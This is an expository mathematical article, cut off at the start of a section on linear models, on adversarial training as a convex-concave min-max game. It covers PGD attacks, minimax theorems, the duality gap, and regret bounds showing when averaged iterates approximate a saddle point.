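# Convex-concave structure in adversarial training, and when averaging the iterates gives a valid equilibrium estimate

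## Adversarial training as a game between a trainer and an adversary

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to keep working on inputs that someone has altered to make it fail. These alterations can change the model's answer even when they are too small for a person to see. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on handwritten digits to 99.2% accuracy on test images. When a simple attack shifted every pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 6.4%. When they trained the same kind of network on attacked images from the start, it still classified 89.3% correctly under the strongest attack they ran.

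Adversarial training is a two-player game. The trainer chooses the model's parameters to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are, and the adversary chooses alterations to the inputs to raise it. The theory of such games dates back to 1928. One part of the theory guarantees that if the loss is convex in the trainer's choice and concave in the adversary's, the game has an equilibrium, and the average of the points a suitable algorithm visits is close to an equilibrium. It is not obvious that the losses of neural networks have this shape. If they don't, how much of the guarantee still holds depends on which assumption fails and what the equilibrium estimate is for.

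### The min-max formula

Mądry and colleagues pose the problem as follows:

minimise over θ: ρ(θ) = E [ max over δ in S of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is an input such as an image, and y is its correct label. The loss ℓ is usually the cross-entropy, which is small when the model puts high probability on y. E is the average over the data. S is the set of allowed perturbations, typically all changes δ that move no pixel by more than ε, which makes S a cube with sides of length 2ε. The inner maximisation is an attack on a fixed model. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that the loss is computed on the attacked inputs.

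With a finite training set of n examples, it helps to collect all the perturbations into one long list δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ) and write

L(θ, δ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) and φ(θ) = max over δ of L(θ, δ).

The adversary chooses each δᵢ independently, so the maximum of the average equals the average of the maxima, and φ, the worst-case loss, is the finite-sample version of ρ. In the lecture notes *Minimax*, Yu (2022) exchanges the maximum and the average in the same way, by letting the perturbation be a function of the example.

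A small worst-case loss is a strong guarantee because it covers every perturbation in S, including ones nobody has thought to try. But someone has to compute the maximum loss over S.

### One training step

Nobody can search the whole of S when an image has thousands of pixels, so the adversary climbs. The cheapest climb is the fast gradient sign method, a single step to x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ, x, y)). It computes how the loss responds to each pixel and pushes every pixel to its limit in the harmful direction. Projected gradient ascent takes many smaller steps:

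xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed one. (The literature says projected gradient descent, or PGD, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

For the digits, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3, α = 0.01 and 40 steps from a random starting point. The adversary may move a pixel whose original value is 0.50 anywhere between 0.20 and 0.80. If the random start puts the pixel at 0.62 and brightening it keeps raising the loss, it reaches 0.80 after 18 steps. The projection holds it there for the other 22 steps while the rest of the image keeps changing.

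The trainer then treats the attacked image as if it were the training example and takes one ordinary gradient step on the parameters:

θ ← θ − η · ∇_θ ℓ(θ, x + δ, y)

with η as the learning rate and an average over a batch of images. The next batch brings a fresh attack, against the new parameters. For small colour photographs the attack took seven steps, so each update cost eight gradient computations where normal training needs one.

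The adversary will change the attack as soon as θ moves, so this does not obviously lower the worst-case loss. The justification is Danskin's theorem. If the loss is smooth in θ and exactly one δ attains the maximum, then the gradient of φ at θ equals the gradient of L(θ, δ) at that δ, with δ held fixed. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their practice departs from the theorem in two ways: their networks contain units with kinks, and their search for δ finds local maxima rather than the global one. They also extend the result to any maximiser, unique or not, which fails in general. For example, if L(θ, δ) = θδ with δ between −1 and 1, then φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser and the gradient at δ = 1 is 1, but a step in the opposite direction raises φ. In their experiments, the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily.

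### Bowls, domes and saddles

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph:

f(ta + (1 − t)b) ≤ t f(a) + (1 − t) f(b) for every t between 0 and 1.

A convex function is shaped like a bowl. Reversing the inequality that defines convexity gives a concave function, which is shaped like a dome. Any local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, and likewise for the maxima of a concave function, so a player who keeps stepping in the right direction cannot get stuck at a suboptimal point.

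A loss L(θ, δ) is convex-concave if it is a bowl in θ for every fixed δ and a dome in δ for every fixed θ. The simplest case has a single parameter w and a single number δ, with f(w, δ) = w² − δ². Its graph looks like a mountain pass. Walk along the w-axis and the ground rises on either side of the origin; walk along the δ-axis and it falls. Put both players at (0, 0), where the loss is 0. If the trainer alone moves to w = 0.5, the loss goes up to 0.25. If the adversary alone moves to δ = 0.5, it drops to −0.25. Neither wants to move. In general, (θ*, δ*) is a saddle point when

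L(θ*, δ) ≤ L(θ*, δ*) ≤ L(θ, δ*) for all θ and all δ,

and this is what a Nash equilibrium amounts to when one player's loss is the other's gain.

Papers on deep learning also use "saddle point" for any flat point where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others, and Yu warns students not to confuse this with an equilibrium of the game. The function δ² − w² has such a point at the origin, but it is not an equilibrium because the trainer can lower the loss by changing w.

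### Who moves first

Nash equilibrium applies to games in which both players choose at once. In adversarial training, the trainer chooses a model first, and the adversary can study it before attacking. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that this order is part of the problem's definition. *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2025) likewise treats the minimising player as a leader and the maximising player as a follower.

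Moving second cannot hurt. Write ψ(δ) for the lowest loss that any parameters reach against δ. Then for any θ and any δ,

ψ(δ) ≤ L(θ, δ) ≤ φ(θ).

ψ does not depend on θ and φ does not depend on δ, so the largest value of ψ is at most the smallest value of φ. In other words, max-min never exceeds min-max. This holds whatever the shape of L.

The inequality can be strict, as Kılınç-Karzan and Nemirovski (2025) show with a small example in their textbook chapter *Saddle points*. Let w and δ both lie between 0 and 1, and let the loss be (w − δ)², which the trainer minimizes and the adversary maximizes. If the trainer commits first, its best choice is w = 1/2; the adversary then picks δ = 0 or 1, and the loss is 1/4. If the adversary commits first, the trainer copies its choice and the loss is 0. There is no saddle point, because at every pair (w, δ) at least one player can do better by moving.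 The problem is that the loss is convex in δ as well as in w.

### What the minimax theorems require

A minimax theorem gives conditions under which the order of moves does not matter. John von Neumann proved the first one in 1928 for finite games, where each player picks a probability distribution over a finite list of moves and the expected loss is linear in each distribution. Simons's *Minimax Theorems and Their Proofs* traces later results, including von Neumann's 1937 extension to continuous functions on compact convex sets (in finite dimensions, compact means closed and bounded).

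The convenient version of the minimax theorem for adversarial training is what Kılınç-Karzan and Nemirovski call the Sion–Kakutani theorem. If θ and δ each range over a nonempty compact convex set, and L is continuous and convex-concave, then a saddle point exists.

Their proof is worth following, because it isolates what each half of the assumption contributes. Shift the loss by a constant so that max-min is zero. For every δ, the parameters that keep the loss at or below zero then form a nonempty set, and convexity in θ makes that set convex. The proof needs one θ that lies in all of these sets at once. By Helly's theorem, a result about intersections of convex sets, it is enough to find a common point for any N + 1 of them, where N is the number of parameters. So take N + 1 perturbations δ₀, …, δ_N. A lemma that rests on convexity in θ supplies weights νᵢ, adding up to one, such that the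 best the trainer can do against the worst of these perturbations equals the best it can do against the weighted average Σ νᵢ L(θ, δᵢ). Concavity in δ now gives

Σ νᵢ L(θ, δᵢ) ≤ L(θ, Σ νᵢ δᵢ).

The right-hand side is the loss against a single averaged perturbation. Some θ keeps this loss at or below zero, which completes the argument. The argument uses concavity only to show that the loss against the averaged perturbation is at least the average of the losses against the separate perturbations. The case for averaging the iterates relies on the same inequality.

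Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, proves that min-max equals max-min under weaker assumptions. The function must be quasi-convex in the minimizing variable and quasi-concave in the maximizing variable, one of the two sets must be compact, and a one-sided form of continuity must hold in each variable. A function is quasi-convex if, for any level, the points where it lies at or below that level form a convex set. In one dimension, such a function may decrease and then increase without being convex, as √|w| does. A function is quasi-concave if its negative is quasi-convex. The continuity condition cannot be dropped. Sion gives a function on the unit square that takes only the values 0 and 1 and has both quasi-properties, but violates the continuity condition and has a max-min of 0 and a min-max of 1.

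The extra generality of Sion's conditions is of limited use here. A training loss is a sum over examples, and Yu points out that a sum of quasi-convex functions need not be quasi-convex. For instance, √|w| and √|w − 1| are both quasi-convex, but their sum equals 1 at w = 0 and w = 1 and about 1.41 at w = 0.5. Even a loss that satisfies all of Sion's conditions may not justify averaging the iterates, because a quasi-convex function can be larger at the mean iterate than its mean over the run. Suppose a run visits w = 0 nine times and w = 1 once. The mean of √|w| over the run is 0.1, but its value at the mean iterate, w = 0.1, is about 0.32.

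The adversary's set S is a closed cube, so it is compact and convex. The trainer's parameters usually range over all real numbers, which do not form a compact set. For a convex-concave loss, the minimax and maximin values are still equal in this case, but a saddle point may not exist. For example, the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ʷ) keeps falling toward 0 as w grows but never reaches it, so no value of w minimizes the loss.

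### The duality gap

No algorithm lands exactly on a saddle point, so the theory needs a measure of closeness. The duality gap of a pair is

gap(θ, δ) = φ(θ) − ψ(δ),

the worst-case loss at θ minus the lowest loss that any parameters reach against δ. Add and subtract L(θ, δ), and the gap splits into what the adversary could gain by moving alone plus what the trainer could gain by moving alone. It is therefore never negative, and it is zero exactly at a saddle point. (Some authors use the same term for the difference between min-max and max-min. That difference is the smallest value the gap can take over all pairs.)

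For w² − δ² with w and δ both between −1 and 1, φ(w) = w² and ψ(δ) = −δ², so the gap φ(w) − ψ(δ) at (0.5, 0.2) is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. For (w − δ)², the gap is at least 1/4 for every pair.

A small gap certifies that θ is nearly optimal, even when the equilibrium is unknown. Since ψ(δ) never exceeds the minimum of φ, a gap of 0.01 proves that the worst-case loss of θ is within 0.01 of the best achievable. Checking the gap requires solving, or at least bounding, both optimisation problems, which is very hard for a neural network.

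### An equilibrium that does not minimise the loss

The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a model of adversarial supervised learning that reaches an equilibrium in a different way. The learner picks a hypothesis w from a nonempty, compact, convex set W. The adversary is a fixed continuous rule f that maps each hypothesis to a probability distribution over examples, with more weight on those the hypothesis handles poorly. A second rule assigns the labels, and the loss is convex in w. Let h(w) be the set of hypotheses that minimize expected loss on examples from f(w). An equilibrium is a w* that belongs to h(w*), which means the learner cannot reduce its expected loss on examples from f(w*) by switching to another hypothesis.

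At least one such point always exists, by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem applies to any rule that sends each point of a compact convex set to a nonempty convex subset of that set, provided the rule has a closed graph, which is a form of continuity. The rule h meets these conditions because an expected loss is a weighted average of convex functions, so it is convex and its minimisers form a convex set, and Berge's maximum theorem implies that h has a closed graph.

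This argument does not assume concavity, and its conclusion is correspondingly weaker. The fixed point need not minimise the loss that the learner actually incurs, because the adversary might respond to some other hypothesis with easier examples. For instance, suppose each example is a number x between 0 and 1, the loss is (w − x)² + x, and the adversary responds to w with x = (1 + w)/2. The only fixed point is w = 1, where the loss is 1, but at w = 0 the adversary responds with x = 1/2 and the loss is 3/4. In some applications this does not matter, because it is enough for the learner to have low regret, meaning that no other single hypothesis would have done much better in hindsight.

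The warning lapses when the game is zero-sum and has a saddle point (θ*, δ*). For any other θ,

φ(θ*) = L(θ*, δ*) ≤ L(θ, δ*) ≤ φ(θ),

so no parameters have a lower worst-case loss than θ*. A theorem in *Saddle points* completes the picture: a saddle point exists exactly when the trainer's problem and the adversary's problem both have solutions and their values agree.

One can try to force this case within Taylor's model by making f always return an example that maximises the learner's loss. Any fixed point is then a saddle point, but f may not be continuous. In the matching game (w − δ)², the adversary's best response jumps from 1 to 0 as w passes 1/2, so no continuous f can always return a best response.

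### Three things an estimate can be

"A valid equilibrium estimate" is thus ambiguous, and an argument for averaging can be right under one reading and wrong under another.

Someone who has to release a model wants near-optimal parameters, meaning a θ whose worst-case loss φ(θ) is within a small tolerance of the minimum. They can discard the perturbations found during training. This target makes sense whatever the shape of the loss. Jin and colleagues call an exact minimizer, paired with the adversary's best response, a global minimax point. They show that one exists for every continuous loss on compact sets, but finding it is NP-hard in general.

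An approximate saddle point is a stronger requirement. It is a pair (θ, δ) with a small duality gap, so θ is near-optimal and δ stays damaging even if the trainer knows it before choosing parameters. Such a pair may not exist. Jin and colleagues prove that sin(x + y) has no saddle point on the plane. The matching game has none either, although w = 1/2 is exactly optimal in that game.

An approximate mixed equilibrium is a pair of probability distributions, one over parameters and one over perturbations, such that neither player can gain much by switching from their own. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that min-max and max-min are equal when both players may randomise, so approximate mixed equilibria exist. In the matching game, the adversary chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability and the trainer chooses 1/2. The expected loss is 1/4, and neither player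 can gain by switching.

Averaging the adversary's two moves gives δ = 1/2, which does no damage to a trainer at w = 1/2. A single run of play can therefore contain a good mixed equilibrium and near-optimal parameters even though its averaged pair is far from a saddle point.

### A modelling assumption

Treating adversarial training as a convex-concave game is a modelling assumption. Mądry and colleagues call their formula a saddle point problem, but they don't claim that it is convex-concave. They write that solving it involves "a non-convex outer minimization problem and a non-concave inner maximization problem". They were optimistic because, in their experiments, attacks from many random starting points ended at similar loss values, and training against those attacks worked. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly describes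 games between neural networks as usually nonconvex-nonconcave, and notes that alternating gradient steps can cycle or settle at points without any equilibrium guarantee.

The convex-concave assumption makes the game much easier to solve. In *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) measure difficulty by the number of times an algorithm must query the value or gradient of a smooth function of two d-dimensional variables. In the convex-concave case, the number of queries needed for an approximate global solution grows polynomially with d and with the logarithm of the desired precision. If the function is concave for the maximising player but not convex for the minimising one, polynomially many queries are still enough to find a local solution. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that when the function has neither property, every algorithm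 needs exponentially many queries on the hardest functions, even to find an approximate stationary point, which is a pair at which neither player's gradient offers an improvement larger than the tolerance.

The bound applies to the worst functions an opponent could construct, and a real network's loss may not be one of them. Experiments by Mądry and colleagues give some evidence that it is not, at least for the adversary's half of the problem. But these experiments covered only particular networks and data, so they have to be repeated for each new kind of model.

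## Why averaging works, step by step

Suppose that the loss is convex-concave and that the trainer and the adversary play for T steps. They leave behind a list of pairs (θ₁, δ₁), …, (θ_T, δ_T). None of these pairs needs to be near a saddle point, and in some games they circle one forever. The averaged iterates

θ̄ = (1/T) Σ θₜ and δ̄ = (1/T) Σ δₜ

still form an approximate saddle point, provided that neither player could have done much better over the run with a single fixed choice. (The averages are legal moves because the allowed sets are convex. If every δₜ changes each pixel by at most ε, so does their mean.)

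### Regret

A player's regret is its total loss over the run minus that of the best single fixed choice in hindsight. For the trainer this is

R_θ = Σ L(θₜ, δₜ) − min over θ of Σ L(θ, δₜ).

The adversary wants the loss to be high, so its regret has the signs reversed:

R_δ = max over δ of Σ L(θₜ, δ) − Σ L(θₜ, δₜ).

Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, introduces regret with a guessing game. In each round a player guesses a number x between 0 and 1, an opponent chooses a number y in the same range, and the player's loss is (x − y)². This is the matching game from the previous section, seen from the trainer's side. If the opponent alternates between 0 and 1, the best fixed guess is 1/2, with a loss of 1/4 per round. A player who matches that loss has zero regret, even though the losses are large. Orabona proves that a player who always guesses the mean of the opponent's past numbers has a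 regret of at most 4 + 4 ln T after T rounds, even if the opponent sees each guess before choosing. After 10,000 rounds that is at most 41 in total, or about 0.004 per round.

An algorithm is no-regret if its regret divided by T goes to zero against any opponent. Orabona traces the idea to James Hannan, who designed such an algorithm for repeated zero-sum games in 1957. Because the definition covers any opponent, the trainer's guarantee holds however the adversary picks its perturbations, and vice versa, so the two guarantees can be added.

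### The proof

The loss that the players actually incurred, Σ L(θₜ, δₜ), enters R_θ with a plus sign and R_δ with a minus sign. When we add the regrets it cancels, and dividing by T leaves

(R_θ + R_δ)/T = max over δ of (1/T) Σ L(θₜ, δ) − min over θ of (1/T) Σ L(θ, δₜ).

This is true for a loss of any shape. The right-hand side looks much like the duality gap of the averaged pair, which is

gap(θ̄, δ̄) = max over δ of L(θ̄, δ) − min over θ of L(θ, δ̄).

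The first expression averages losses, while the gap uses the loss at an average. Jensen's inequality relates the two. For a convex function, the value at the mean of several points is at most the mean of the values at those points. For a concave function, it is at least that mean.

Convexity in θ takes care of the averaged parameters. For every fixed δ,

L(θ̄, δ) ≤ (1/T) Σ L(θₜ, δ).

As this holds for every δ, it also holds for the δ that does the most damage to θ̄, so

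φ(θ̄) ≤ max over δ of (1/T) Σ L(θₜ, δ).

Concavity in δ takes care of the averaged perturbation. For every fixed θ,

L(θ, δ̄) ≥ (1/T) Σ L(θ, δₜ),

and therefore

ψ(δ̄) ≥ min over θ of (1/T) Σ L(θ, δₜ).

Subtracting the bound on ψ(δ̄) from the bound on φ(θ̄) gives the averaging theorem:

gap(θ̄, δ̄) ≤ (R_θ + R_δ)/T.

*Parameter-free Gradient Temporal Difference Learning* (2021) lists this as a "folk theorem". The bound cannot be improved in general, because if the loss is linear in each player's choice, both uses of Jensen's inequality become equalities and the gap equals the sum of the regrets divided by T, as *Alternating Mirror Descent for Constrained Min-Max Games* (2022) points out.

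The proof does not assume that the game has a saddle point. In fact it yields one. Suppose both players use no-regret algorithms on compact convex sets. Then the gap of the averaged pair goes to zero. Since the gap can never be smaller than min-max minus max-min, the two values must agree. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, proved von Neumann's theorem for finite games in this way, with no need for Helly's theorem or fixed points. Their learner keeps a weight on each of its n moves. After every round it multiplies each weight by β raised to the power of the loss that the move would have suffered, where β is a constant between 0 and 1, and it then plays moves in proportion to their weights. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and β is well chosen, its average loss exceeds that of the best fixed distribution by at most

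√(2 ln n / T) + (ln n)/T,

which is about 0.038 for 1,000 moves and 10,000 rounds. The opponent in their proof always picks the most damaging reply. The average of the learner's distributions and the average of the opponent's replies are then both nearly optimal.

The usual reference is the later journal article, *Adaptive game playing using multiplicative weights* (Freund and Schapire, 1999), whose bounds hold for any opponent and any number of rounds. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) credit it with the general principle that the average strategies of two no-regret players converge to an equilibrium of a zero-sum game. In a finite game, the expected loss is automatically convex-concave because it is linear in each player's distribution, but in adversarial training this property has to come from the model and the loss.

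### Convexity in θ is enough for the parameters

Someone who only wants to release a robust model has no use for δ̄. For that purpose the relevant quantity is how far φ(θ̄) lies above the smallest worst-case loss, min φ. No single perturbation does more damage than the worst one, so L(θ, δₜ) ≤ φ(θ) at every step, and

min over θ of (1/T) Σ L(θ, δₜ) ≤ min φ.

Putting this in place of the bound on ψ(δ̄) gives

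φ(θ̄) ≤ min φ + (R_θ + R_δ)/T.

If the loss is convex in the parameters θ and both players have low regret, the averaged parameters are near-optimal for the worst-case loss. This argument doesn't require the loss to be concave in the perturbation δ.

The matching game (w − δ)², which is convex in δ, shows the difference. If the trainer stays at w = 1/2 while the adversary alternates between 0 and 1, both have zero regret, because no fixed w would have given an average loss below 1/4 and no fixed δ would have given one above it. The averaged parameter is optimal, but the averaged pair (1/2, 1/2) has a gap of 1/4.

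However, both regrets have to be low. If the adversary plays δ = 0 and the trainer plays w = 0 at every step, the trainer's regret and loss are both zero. But the worst-case loss at w = 0 is 1, four times the best achievable. The adversary's regret is high, because δ = 1 would have raised the loss to 1 at every step. Low loss on the attacks used in training is therefore weak evidence about φ unless those attacks were good.

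Concavity in δ justifies using the averaged perturbation. It also lets the adversary reach low regret by gradient ascent, which can otherwise get stuck at a local maximum far below the best fixed perturbation. An adversary that can find strong perturbations another way, such as by exhaustive search over a small set, doesn't need concavity to reach low regret.

### An attacker who responds to the current model

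When the adversary computes a fresh attack against each new model, as in the training loop of Mądry and colleagues, the proof is shorter. Let

sₜ = φ(θₜ) − L(θₜ, δₜ)

be the amount by which the attack at step t fell short of the true maximum, and let s̄ be the average of these shortfalls. The maximum of any collection of convex functions is convex, so φ is convex if L is convex in θ. Jensen's inequality then gives

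φ(θ̄) ≤ (1/T) Σ φ(θₜ) = (1/T) Σ L(θₜ, δₜ) + s̄.

By the definition of the trainer's regret, the right-hand side equals

min over θ of (1/T) Σ L(θ, δₜ) + R_θ/T + s̄,

and the minimum in this expression is at most min φ, as before. Therefore

φ(θ̄) − min φ ≤ R_θ/T + s̄.

If the trainer's regret per step is 0.01 and the attacks fall short of the maximum loss by 0.03 on average, the worst-case loss of the averaged parameters is within 0.04 of the best possible. A longer run reduces only the 0.01, so this bound stays above 0.03 unless the attacks improve.

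Measuring s̄ is hard because it requires the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues started attacks from many random points and reached similar losses, which suggests that the shortfall was small on their networks. But all of the attacks could have missed the same rare and much worse perturbation.

Goktas, Zhao and Greenwald (2022), in *Robust No-Regret Learning in Min-Max Stackelberg Games*, prove the result for exact replies in a broader class of games, where the first player's choice can also restrict the second player's options. Their motivation also applies to adversarial training, because in security problems one wants a good strategy for the defender, and the attacker's strategy is of interest only as a test. They show that the number of steps needed for an error of ε grows like 1/ε² when the second player's replies are exact, and like 1/ε³ when the second player has to find each reply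 by gradient ascent. Concavity is useful even to someone who will discard the perturbations, because it guarantees that gradient ascent gets close to the maximum.

This variant also resolves the difficulty with Danskin's theorem at points where φ has a kink, because the proof doesn't require each step to lower φ. In the earlier example, L(θ, δ) = θδ, suppose the trainer starts at θ = 0 with a step size of 0.01 and the adversary picks δ = 1. The trainer moves to −0.01, and the worst-case loss rises from 0 to 0.01. The adversary replies with δ = −1, the trainer moves back to 0, and the cycle repeats. Half of all steps increase the worst-case loss, but the average of the iterates is −0.005, with a worst-case loss of 0.005, which equals the trainer's regret per step.

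### How fast gradient descent-ascent gets there

In gradient descent-ascent, both players take gradient steps at the same time:

θₜ₊₁ = Π( θₜ − η ∇_θ L(θₜ, δₜ) ) and δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + η ∇_δ L(θₜ, δₜ) ),

where Π projects each player back onto its own allowed set. From the trainer's point of view this is online gradient descent, that is, gradient descent on a loss that changes at every step.

To bound the trainer's regret, write gₜ for its gradient at step t and compare the run with any fixed θ in the allowed set. Projection onto a convex set never takes a point further from a member of that set, so

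‖θₜ₊₁ − θ‖² ≤ ‖θₜ − θ‖² − 2η gₜ·(θₜ − θ) + η²‖gₜ‖².

A convex function lies above its tangents, which gives

L(θₜ, δₜ) − L(θ, δₜ) ≤ gₜ·(θₜ − θ).

Combine the two inequalities and add them up over all T steps. Each squared distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so nearly all of them cancel, and what remains is

R_θ ≤ D²/(2η) + ηTG²/2.

D is the largest distance from the starting point to any allowed θ, and G is the largest length of a gradient. Small steps make the first term large, because the trainer takes long to get anywhere. Large steps make the second term large, because it overreacts to each perturbation. The best compromise is η = D/(G√T), and then

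R_θ ≤ DG√T.

The same argument with the signs reversed bounds the adversary's regret, with concavity in δ in place of convexity in θ.

Let D = G = 1 for both players. After 10,000 steps of size 0.01, each regret is at most 100, so the gap of the averaged pair is at most 200/10,000 = 0.02. Reducing this bound to 0.002 requires 1,000,000 steps, and each further tenfold reduction requires a hundred times as many.

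For images, D is larger than 1. A handwritten digit in Mądry and colleagues' experiments has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and the adversary may change each by up to 0.3, so the largest allowed perturbation has length 0.3 × 28 = 8.4. If the gradient of the loss with respect to an image has length at most 1, the adversary's share of the bound after 10,000 steps is 0.084 instead of 0.01. The number of training images does not affect this share, because stacking n perturbations into one vector multiplies D by √n, while averaging the loss over n images divides G by √n.

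For the trainer, D can be infinite, since model parameters are usually unbounded. The bound still holds against every θ within a chosen finite distance D of the start, so it compares the averaged parameters with the best ones in that ball. A lower loss may be possible outside the ball if the loss keeps falling as the parameters grow, as the logistic loss does.

Researchers began averaging the iterates because the iterates themselves were hard to control. According to Ozdaglar (2019), in *Minimax and Saddle Point Problems*, Kenneth Arrow, Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa studied gradient methods for convex-concave functions in continuous time in 1958, and needed strict convexity to prove stability. Uzawa's discrete-step version needed strong convexity and reached only a neighbourhood of the solution. Nemirovski and Yudin (1978), in *Cesari convergence of the gradient method of approximating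 saddle points*, studied the gradient method's running averages instead (this kind of convergence, usually spelled Cesàro, is named after a way of summing series). Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods*, credit Angelia Nedić and Asuman Ozdaglar's 2009 analysis with the 1/√T rate for averaged gradient descent-ascent when the gradients are bounded.

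Mokhtari and colleagues state that rate for the difference between the loss at the averaged pair and the loss at a saddle point. A bound on this difference is weaker than a bound on the duality gap. In the game θδ, the pair (1, 0) has a loss of 0, the same as the saddle point (0, 0), but the worst-case loss at θ = 1 is 1. A bound on the gap rules out such pairs, so it is the better guarantee when the parameters will be used.

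Cai and colleagues note that regret of order √T is the best possible against an opponent who can choose the losses maliciously. Two players who both follow well-behaved algorithms aren't such opponents for each other. Nemirovski showed in *Prox-Method with Rate of Convergence O(1/T) for Variational Inequalities* that, for smooth convex-concave losses, extragradient methods reduce the gap of the averages to order 1/T.

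### Noise, step sizes and weights

Real training computes gradients on small batches, so each gradient is the true one plus noise. Suppose the noise averages to zero given everything that happened before, and let σ be its typical size. *Online Learning in Games* (Mertikopoulos, 2021) distinguishes two ways of measuring regret with noisy gradients. Pseudo-regret compares the run with a choice fixed before the noise is drawn. The noise averages out against such a choice, so the bound DG√T still holds with √(G² + σ²) in place of G. Expected regret allows the comparison to depend on the noise. The duality gap requires expected regret because the best reply to θ̄ depends on the noise that went into θ̄.

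The stricter measure increases the bound moderately. Random errors partly cancel, so the sum of T of them grows only like σ√T, which adds at most Dσ√T to the expected regret. With D = G = σ = 1, the total is about 2.41√T per player, so after 10,000 steps the expected gap is at most 0.048 instead of 0.02. The gap in a single run can be larger than the expected gap. Systematic errors don't average out, so if an attack always falls short, the effect stays in s̄.

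The trainer and the adversary can use different step sizes, because each regret bound involves only that player's own D, G and η. A step ten times too large or too small multiplies the player's bound by about five. Keeping the step fixed as the run gets longer is a more serious problem, because the term D²/(2ηT) vanishes but ηG²/2 does not. With η = 0.1 and G = 1, each player contributes up to 0.05 to the bound however long the run is. Steps that shrink like D/(G√t) avoid this without requiring T to be known in advance, and they raise the bound by a factor of at most 1.5 if D is the diameter of the allowed set.

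The averages need not be uniform. Jensen's inequality holds for any non-negative weights that add up to one, so the proof also works with weighted averages and weighted regrets. But θ̄ and δ̄ must use the same weights, or the incurred losses won't cancel when we add the two regrets. Weighting iterates by step size can therefore break the proof if the two players have different step-size schedules.

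Gao, Kroer and Goldfarb (2019), in *Increasing iterate averaging for solving saddle-point problems*, study averages that give later iterates more weight. With weights proportional to t, the first tenth of the run counts for about 1% of the average instead of 10%, which helps if the starting point was bad. For gradient descent-ascent on bounded sets, working through the proof with these weights and retuning the step size gives a bound about 1.4 times the bound for uniform weights. Uniform weights therefore have a slightly better worst-case bound, though they could easily do worse on some runs.

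### Why analysts adopt the assumption

Convex-concavity is a strong assumption about a loss, but it guarantees that a saddle point exists when the sets are compact. In such a game, a gap that never falls below 1/4 can only mean that the run was too short or the algorithm unsuitable, whereas in the matching game it is a property of the game itself.

The minimum and the maximum can also be swapped. Goktas and colleagues observe that this lets an analyst treat a problem in which one player commits first as a game in which both move at once, and so apply algorithms designed for simultaneous play. It also means that a convex-concave game has perturbations δ for which the lower bound ψ(δ) equals, or comes arbitrarily close to, the best achievable worst-case loss. An engineer could use such perturbations to show that a model is nearly as robust as any model of its kind can be.

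Each player's local optima are global, so gradients are enough. A gradient describes the loss only near a point, and the regret proof could use it to compare θₜ with a distant θ only because a convex function never falls below its tangent. The average of the iterates is also a valid equilibrium estimate, so there is no need to prove that the iterates themselves converge.

There was little to replace the convex-concave assumption. In her 2019 lecture, Ozdaglar listed the nonconvex-nonconcave case as an open problem with progress only in special cases, and Bernasconi and colleagues have since proved an exponential lower bound that rules out a fast method that works for every smooth loss. The trainer also partly controls half of the assumption, convexity in θ, and can choose a model and a loss that satisfy it. Orabona defends restricting attention to convex losses, arguing that the designer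 usually has some say in which losses can occur.

### Why quasi-concavity secures existence but not averaging

Sion's theorem guarantees a saddle point on compact sets for a continuous loss that is convex in θ and merely quasi-concave in δ. It is tempting to conclude that averaging works under the same conditions. It doesn't, because the averaged perturbation relied on

L(θ, δ̄) ≥ (1/T) Σ L(θ, δₜ),

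whereas quasi-concavity gives only

L(θ, δ̄) ≥ the smallest of the values L(θ, δₜ).

Against a given θ, the averaged perturbation may do no more damage than the least effective perturbation of the whole run.

For an example, let θ lie between −1 and 1, let δ lie between 0 and 1, and take

L(θ, δ) = θ(δ² − 1/2).

The loss θ(δ² − 1/2) is linear in θ, hence convex. For fixed θ it is monotone in δ, hence quasi-concave, but it is not concave when θ is positive. The game has a saddle point at θ = 0 and δ = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, where the loss is 0. Now suppose the trainer stays at θ = 0 while the adversary alternates between δ = 0 and δ = 1. The factor δ² − 1/2 alternates between −1/2 and 1/2 and averages to zero, so no fixed θ would have done better than θ = 0. The adversary couldn't have done better either, because the loss at θ = 0 is always 0, so both players have zero regret. But the averaged perturbation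 is δ̄ = 1/2, where the factor is −1/4, and the trainer can lower the loss to −1/4 by moving to θ = 1. The averaged pair therefore has a gap of 1/4, even though the game has a saddle point.

The averaged parameter, θ̄ = 0, is again optimal, because that half of the argument needs only convexity in θ and low regret. But quasi-concavity also makes low regret harder to reach, because the adversary's best fixed perturbation maximises the sum of losses over all the models in the run, and this sum can have several peaks even when each loss has only one.

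## Is the loss convex in the parameters?

Low regret guarantees good averaged parameters only if the loss is convex in θ for every fixed perturbation. Whether it is convex depends on how the parameters enter the model's output.

### Linear models

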